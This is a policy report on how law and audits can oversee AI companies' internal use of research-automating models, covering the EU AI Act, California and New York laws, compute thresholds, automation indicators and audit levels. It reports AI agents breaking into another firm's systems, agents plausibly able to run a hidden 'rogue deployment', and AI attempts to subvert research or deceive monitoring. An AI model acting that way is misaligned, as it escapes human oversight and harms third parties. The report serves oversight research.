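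By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour in a controlled setting, but not a system that a company develops to make better use of its chips when training commercial models. The analogy is imperfect because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, are enormous, and a basic discovery about how AI systems learn may later end up in a product. Even so, most companies would struggle to use this exemption for their main research agents, because the models inside them usually have other uses.

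Whether the Act applies also depends on location. It may apply if staff in the EU use an internal system, or if a company runs the system elsewhere and its EU staff use the output. A US company might therefore avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its output away from its European offices. If the company later released the next model in Europe, the Act would cover that model, but the internal system would already have finished its work.

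### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make more specific commitments about their most capable models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must evaluate covered models for this ability. They must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and may keep developing or using the model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must also report how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

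The Code handles later changes better than a one-time approval would. For example, a company may have to update its report on a model after giving it new tools or more compute to run on. But the company decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety assessment, so the series of 2% improvements described above could still escape review.

The detailed report is also due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. Regulators would also receive reports of serious incidents, but might learn little about what the model can do.

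Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also tell a company to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers commitments to address such a risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

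Article 93 does not explicitly allow the Commission to stop internal use. The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability to others. If an internal model legally counts as on the market, the Commission could argue that these powers cover it. The Commission could also try to order a pause in internal use as a way of reducing risk, but only after an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU.

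The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for internal models because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them.

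### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly address internal use. They apply to companies that train models above a compute threshold, and most of their duties fall on large developers. Kwon and Casper analysed both laws as they stood in January 2026 and found that the provisions on internal use were almost identical.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and companies must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. But several other duties do not depend on release. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also explain how they review their risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter,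 they must send regulators a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much work the model does or how heavily the company relies on it. A company could run thousands of agents on a new model for several weeks and maintain that it was still testing the model.

The quarterly summaries let regulators follow changes over time, but much can change between them. If an internal model is two months ahead of the public ones, its developer might start using it, build on its work and release it before the next summary is due. The AI-led share of Anthropic's research, for example, rose from about 1% to 26% in five months, less than two reporting periods. Companies also set their own criteria for which model changes require new disclosures. Regulators receive summaries instead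 of the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries' accuracy.

The two laws differ in how they help regulators find out about problems:

- **Incidents:** New York requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
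- **Registration:** New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew their registration every two years. This tells regulators which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have. California has no equivalent requirement.
- **Whistleblowers:** California protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer who noticed a problem while working on something else might not qualify for this protection. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

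Neither law explicitly gives officials the power to stop a model. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised to pause under certain conditions could break the law by continuing. But the company writes its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days.

The table compares the three laws.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
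|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers duties?** | Placing a model on the EU market, or putting a system into service | Release to a third party for transparency reports; other duties also cover internal use | The same as California, plus registration before developing or operating a model in New York |
| **Does it cover internal deployment?** | Probably, if the model is part of a system used in the EU, but this is unsettled | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Yes, with the same ambiguity |
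| **Does it follow later changes?** | Yes, but companies that sign the Code judge which changes are material | Partly, through quarterly summaries and criteria that companies set | Partly, in the same way |
| **Who can order a stop?** | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but has no explicit power over internal use | No official has an explicit power | No official has an explicit power |

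### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications of new models before they reached the market. This lets the government examine models earlier than it could under a law that applies only once a model is released, but a company may already have used a model internally for weeks or months by the time officials test it.

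President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June he signed a revised order, which directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

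The administration finished this framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The framework reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of a model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would limit internal deployment directly, but only during the review and only for companies that chose to submit their models. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed it. Even some companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were unsure whether they could submit them.

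On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name does not mean that the accord covers only AI far beyond human ability, because Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

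Such controls could be useful for internal deployment, because a company can audit a model without releasing it. But the Accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the deal as "police yourselves". If a company abandoned its audits, the government could criticise it publicly but could not use the Accord to fine the company or stop a model.

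The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. To do this, legislators or officials would have to settle questions that a voluntary promise can leave open, such as who counts as an independent auditor and what happens when an audit finds a serious problem.

Federal law could also weaken state rules. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. A separate bipartisan draft would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing their provisions on internal use, the US would lose its most explicit legal duties in this area.

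### How far existing law already reaches

AI companies have to follow general laws as well as those written specifically for AI. Under negligence law, for example, a company can be liable for carelessly harming someone whether or not it has released a product. If a company's research agent broke into another firm's computers, that firm could argue that the developer had failed to contain the agent. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to guard against dangers that legislators have not anticipated, which partly makes up for how slowly laws are passed.

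Liability also helps with the lack of evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records once a case has begun. But the victim first has to discover the harm and connect it to the company. If thousands of agents contributed to a decision that nobody fully understood, the victim may struggle to show which precaution the company should have taken. Compensation also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the damage could cost far more than the company is worth.

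EU data protection law can apply when a company uses an AI system to analyse its users' personal data, even if nobody outside the company can use the system. It would be much less relevant to an agent that only wrote code for training the next model.

Duties to report incidents can also apply before release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents even if they never release the model involved, and companies in California and New York must state whether an incident was associated with internal use. Benifei's complaint about the Hugging Face break-in suggests that these duties do not yet ensure officials hear about incidents promptly. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports cover failures but not normal operations, so officials may not notice growing risks until something goes wrong.

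Governments can sometimes use older powers to restrict a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress called this use of export controls unprecedented. The US government can therefore act quickly without a new AI law. But export controls are designed to restrict who can receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to regulating how a US company uses its own model within the country.

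Under these laws, AI companies arguably have some duties before they release a model, but the laws do much less to help a regulator intervene before internal use causes harm. Kwon and Casper argue that governments could close much of this gap by applying the safety and security requirements for public models to comparable internal ones, without designing a new system of regulation. Companies already have procedures for meeting those requirements, so the extra cost might be modest.

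Legislators would still have to decide which internal uses to cover. Too broad a definition might require researchers to complete a formal assessment before trying a small experiment, while too narrow a definition could let companies exempt almost any internal use by calling it research. One option is to use criteria such as whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely related to the risk, but regulators would have to trust companies to apply them honestly. A threshold based on the total compute used to run an internal model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

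## Can the amount of computing power tell regulators which systems to watch?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to help decide which models face their strictest AI rules. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Training compute is a crude measure because it counts arithmetic operations and doesn't measure what the finished model can do. But developers can estimate it before a model exists, when they can estimate very little else that a regulator might want to know.

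### Why regulators count compute

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, which developers have to plan for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, bases much of its case for thresholds on these facts. A law can apply before training begins, because developers can estimate the compute in advance, and officials can verify the amount afterwards. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that the supply of chips is concentrated among a few suppliers and that compute is "excludable", meaning that suppliers can withhold it.

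These advantages matter little unless compute is related to capability. A language model's "loss", the size of its errors in predicting text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and accuracy rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, but a nearly correct answer in arithmetic is still wrong. Sudden gains support the case for thresholds, because a model trained with more compute than any before it may have abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

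### Working out training compute

For most language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has about twice as many parameters and was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

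Officials can check such a figure against the hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. They would finish the run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 52 days. If the company reported only half that compute, it would have to explain what the chips did for the other 26 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture.

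### What crossing a threshold triggers

The table shows the main thresholds in the EU and California.

| Training compute | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | The Commission will usually treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. |
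| 10^26 FLOP | California | The developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. If its revenue also exceeds $500 million a year, it must publish a safety framework and send regulators summaries of internal risks. |

New York, Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives use the same threshold as California, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

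These laws can apply before a developer finishes training a model. Under the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using enough compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

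A law's other definitions can matter as much as its compute threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### How well does compute still predict capability?

Compute still distinguishes models that differ greatly. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts the leading models of late 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). From those two numbers alone, a regulator would correctly guess which models were more capable.

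Training compute is a much worse guide to ranking models that used similar amounts of it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many techniques applied after the main training run improve a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and some improve it as much as using more than 20 times would. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore outperform one trained with 10^26, even though only the second would be above California's threshold.

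GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, but smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length did better at competition mathematics. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the research centre GovAI, cites an assessment of GPT-4.5 as part of its evidence that the assumptions behind computing-power thresholds may no longer hold.

The most recent evidence comes from METR, which found that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, compute is becoming a worse guide to capability at the company where automated research is best documented. But this evidence covers only one company, and the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

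### How self-improvement weakens the measure

A company that uses AI to improve its models can make them much more capable without a large new training run, most simply through small updates. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^24 every month. The model never reaches California's threshold if the law counts only the main run, but if updates also count, the fourth one puts it over the threshold, although that update may matter no more than the third. A company whose models already use 10^27 FLOP has passed every threshold in the table, so it will not cross another one as its models improve.

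The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count than the compute used for pretraining. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer uses the scores to adjust its parameters. Generating the attempts takes compute that the formula above leaves out, and the developer may discard many of them. Reinforcement learning can also have a large effect relative to the compute it uses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that training a model to make good use of extra compute at run time can take very little compute. The machines need to exchange parameter updates less often than in pretraining, so a company can spread the work across several sites, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

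*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the current regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to the compute a model uses when it runs. Yet a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. Run-time compute also determines how many research agents a company can use. Chan and colleagues estimated OpenAI's volume at 10 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need about 4 × 10^24 operations a day, so running it for four and a half days would take as much compute as training it did.

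Another way to stay below a threshold is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens would need only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could gain much of the stronger model's ability. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision to match California's law. *Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on reusing parts of existing models and on "model expansion", in which a developer builds a larger model out of a trained smaller one.

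Better algorithms cause a more general problem, because they reduce the compute that everyone needs. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold fall takes

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

In about two years, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 10^25, which is well below California's threshold. If AI made this progress ten times as fast, it would take about 2.5 months. Both figures depend on the current pace of progress, which researchers estimate differently.

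| Current pace of efficiency gains | Time for a tenfold fall | Time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 9 months | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 2.5 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 15 months | 6.5 weeks |

The first row uses an older estimate that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, and the last uses the recent pace from the discussion of returns to research effort. A year at ten times the middle pace would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Algorithms might well stop improving before then, but a fixed threshold would be useless long before they stopped.

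### Critics and defenders

AI researcher Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On this view, a better number would not help for long, because legislators would have to predict how data, algorithms and methods of using models will change, which even the researchers who develop them can't do reliably. Risk also depends on what a model is for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers reversed its goal, it found tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, in less than six hours. Models like this can require far less compute than a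 frontier language model.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these facts but reject the conclusion. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, and Leonie Koessler treat thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as the closer look takes few resources and the filter misses few dangerous models. Without one, regulators would have to test every model or rely on developers to report dangerous ones voluntarily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests can't replace compute as the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every risk.

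In response to the efficiency problem, defenders also argue that the first models to reach a new capability will probably still use a lot of compute, so a threshold will cover them. Regulators and researchers can then study those models and prepare defences before models that use less compute catch up. This is persuasive if catching up takes two years, but much less so if it takes 2.5 months, since testing a model, agreeing on a safeguard and getting hospitals or power companies to install it could easily take longer. If AI research accelerates greatly, a threshold could still identify the most capable models, but it might no longer give regulators and researchers enough time to prepare.

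### Counting later modifications

Legislators can close some of the gaps by counting compute over a model's whole life. SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The EU AI Act's explanatory notes also include synthetic data, which would cover some of the compute a stronger model uses to generate training material for a weaker one. This wording fits poorly when an agent spends a week inventing a better training algorithm. That work might improve the next model more than any batch of data, but it is unclear whether the agent's compute should count towards that model's total.

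The EU treats all later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing its training into small steps. But since the updates never create a new model, they don't require the developer to notify the Commission again. Once a model is over the threshold, regulators have to rely on the developer's other duties, such as updating its safety report, to learn of important changes.

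In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so most of it would not trigger those duties. SB 53's threshold is based on the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

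Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 10^27 FLOP and improves it with another 10^25. In California, the start-up has used only a tenth of the compute that would make it a frontier developer. In the EU, it has used 1% of the original training compute, far below the threshold of one third. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for models with systemic risk as a fixed amount, a third of 10^25 FLOP. The start-up would exceed that and owe the full set of systemic-risk duties. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100 for this model, so developers need to know which one the Commission will apply.

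California considered another approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, cost more than $10 million. This rule would have covered large modifications but not cheap ones, even if they greatly improved the model.

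### Revising the thresholds

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. California's process is slower. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature make changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

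A regulator that could change a compute threshold quickly would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Training is becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold, because less compute is enough to produce a dangerous model. But budgets are also growing, so more models cross the threshold each year, and that is a reason to raise it. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden used that figure in a 2023 executive order. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

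This disagreement has reached Washington, where Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in October 2026 that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Sacks objects that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, which could favour large companies that can afford to comply. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP would achieve in 4.2 years what takes 10^27 now, or in about five months at ten times that pace. A low threshold burdens some harmless developers now in order to cover dangerous models later. The EU reduces this burden by letting developers argue that their models are not among the most capable.

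Regulators could also set a threshold relative to the largest training run, so that it rises as companies train larger models. One tenth of the largest run would currently be about 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable and suit a law meant for monitoring the leading companies. It would be a bad way to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed to reach that level fell.

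Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP used two years from now would count as 9 × 10^25 of today's FLOP. But the adjustment requires knowing how efficient a company's algorithms are, and companies keep the best ones secret, so compute would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

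### Adding tests of capability

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, as long as its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, instead set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. A lower threshold for one subject is easier to apply than a case-by-case decision, but officials have to know in advance which subjects are dangerous.

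For self-improvement, the most relevant test would measure how much a model speeds up AI research. Regulators using it would watch a small, efficient model that was unusually good at designing experiments, but not a large one that only generated videos. The Center for Data Innovation, which thinks current thresholds have no strong technical basis, wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

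Capability tests also have weaknesses. Developers can run them only once a model exists, and by then it may already be helping to build the next one. Results also depend on the tools and running time that testers give the model, and METR has found that research ability is getting harder to measure. Compute and capability tests therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives, with officials using planned compute to decide when to prepare and then test results to decide which duties apply. Officials would still need a way to find capable models below the compute threshold, such as requiring developers to report surprising results.

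### Counting a company's spending or total compute

A threshold can also apply to a company instead of a single model. A company-level threshold suits self-improvement better in one respect, because a company can divide its work among many models and updates but still has to pay for all of it. One test in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure filed with the state Attorney General, is whether a company spends more than $500 million a year on AI research and development. Other tests concern capital, revenue, staff and training compute.

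SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and used all its compute to improve its own models would avoid those duties, even though it might be closer to full recursive self-improvement than a competitor with millions of customers. A threshold based on research spending instead of revenue would cover it.

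Total compute would be harder to disguise than revenue. Running for a year, 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A company's total would include pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and research agents, so the company could not avoid the threshold by moving compute from training to run time. But the total would also include answering customers' questions. A popular chatbot could push a company that did little research over the threshold, so regulators might want separate figures for research and customer use. They would also need those figures to limit research compute.

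A company-wide threshold would miss a small group that distilled a powerful model with little computing power, and regulators could not use it to decide which of a large company's systems to examine. But it could give them a reason to ask the company for a list of its internal models, including ones too small or too new to cross a threshold for individual models.

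## How could outsiders see what happens inside an AI company?

A regulator with a list of a company's internal models would not know what the company does with them. It would also need to find out how much of the company's research AI does, how fast the models are improving, who approves wider internal use of a new model, and what has gone wrong. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds two harder questions: whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and whether training might hide evidence of bad behaviour instead of removing the cause.

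### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far a company has automated its research and how well people still oversee it. The table groups them by the question they help answer.

| Question | Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **How much research does AI do?** | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Staff misjudge their own speed, and may stop counting a task once AI takes it over |
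| | Researchers' time, logged by software | Company priorities also change how people spend time, and the software misses thinking away from the screen |
| | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human tasks |
| | Division of compute among training, experiments, agents and customers | Customer demand or more efficient agents can change the shares |
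| | Compute as a share of research spending | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| **How fast are capabilities rising?** | Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Models may reach the top score, or may have seen the answers in training |
| | Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results depend on which people and tasks the experimenters choose |
| | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | It does not show whether the best achievable score has risen, or whether AI caused the gain |
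| **Who approves wider use?** | AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
| | Lists of what agents may do without approval | Staff may grant exceptions easily, or approve requests without reading them |
| **What has gone wrong?** | Trials in which an AI tries to sabotage research on instruction | They do not show whether it would try unprompted |
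| | Tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) | Tests are shorter and simpler than real research |
| | Defects in work that AI produced | Someone has to notice a defect before anyone can count it |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert real research | The best-hidden attempts never enter the count |

Many of these figures are more useful together than alone. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and raises its spending on research compute from $4 billion to $9 billion. Compute's share of the total rises from 80% to 90%. Agents may be replacing researchers, or the company may just be training a bigger model. Knowing how much compute went to agents and how much to training would show which is happening.

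Most of the indicators record automation that has already happened. Test scores can give an earlier warning, but according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning its models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. The indicators could also miss a large speedup in progress if it came from automating one human task that had been holding up everything else.

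Companies could report headcount, compute and spending fairly easily, because they already keep those records. Reporting defects would take much more work, since a company would first have to track which parts of its code and analysis came from AI.

### What outsiders have learned so far

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures of this kind in September 2026, using different parts of a scheme from Epoch AI. Anthropic rated how large a role AI played in each piece of research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, including the 26% that it led. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the kind of work. Nobody can convert one set into the other, so the figures do not show which company has automated more.

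OpenAI also reported how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures measure cost, so they would double if an agent needed twice as many tokens for the same job. Each researcher was also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI cautions that its compute had grown too.

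Neither company measured whether its staff understand what the agents produce, and neither said what figures would make it slow down. Anthropic's safety framework does set a threshold for automated research, which is reached when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. But nobody can tell whether the company has reached that threshold from the share of research that AI leads.

Surveys have been especially hard to interpret. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Even people who accept a survey result can disagree about what it implies. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's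 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary gain at around fivefold, close to what staff reported.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR tested their most capable internal models, with access to the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, and studied non-public information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

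That finding is more directly relevant to danger than any of the companies' September figures. But it covers a single month, and METR published it in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Outsiders also got only vague answers about automation. Google, for example, described using AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. A regulator could not use such an answer to track change from quarter to quarter.

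### Mandatory reports

The cheapest way for a regulator to get comparable figures is to require companies to report them. The regulator would define each figure and set how often it was due. The company would collect the data, and a named executive would confirm that it was accurate. The regulator would then compare it with earlier reports and with other companies' reports, and ask about anything odd. Some state laws already require summaries of internal risks, and a California bill by Senator Josh Becker would require companies to report their compute monthly. In March 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research.

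Chan and colleagues recommend that companies confidentially report four indicators to governments: AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. AI's role in decisions and the division of compute are among the most commercially sensitive. A rival that knew how a company divided its compute could infer a lot about its strategy.

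Publishing only industry-wide totals or averages can protect trade secrets, but it works poorly when there are few companies. Suppose three companies devote 10%, 10% and 70% of their research compute to agents. The published average would be 30%, which would hide that one company had automated far more than the others. Each company could also subtract its own figure from the total to learn the sum of the other two. The regulator would therefore need the individual figures, even if the public saw only the average.

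Companies might also understate automation in their answers to avoid regulation, or overstate it to impress investors. Even an honest company can report only what it knows. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so a truthful report written during those months would have omitted it.

### Third-party audits

An auditor can check a company's claims instead of relying on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit and gives its own loose estimates of the costs.

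| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| **2. Moderate** | Several months; safety documents, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
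| **3. High** | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An audit starts with an agreement about its scope and level. The auditors then repeat some of the company's tests, compare its written policies with records of actual decisions, and interview staff. The company can correct factual errors in a draft but should not be able to influence the conclusions. The public sees a summary, while the full report goes to the board and, in some cases, regulators.

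Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The difference between the second and third levels matters for self-improving AI because only at the third would auditors expect to find a major training run the company had hidden. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. The fourth, which could also help verify agreements between rival states, would take longer.

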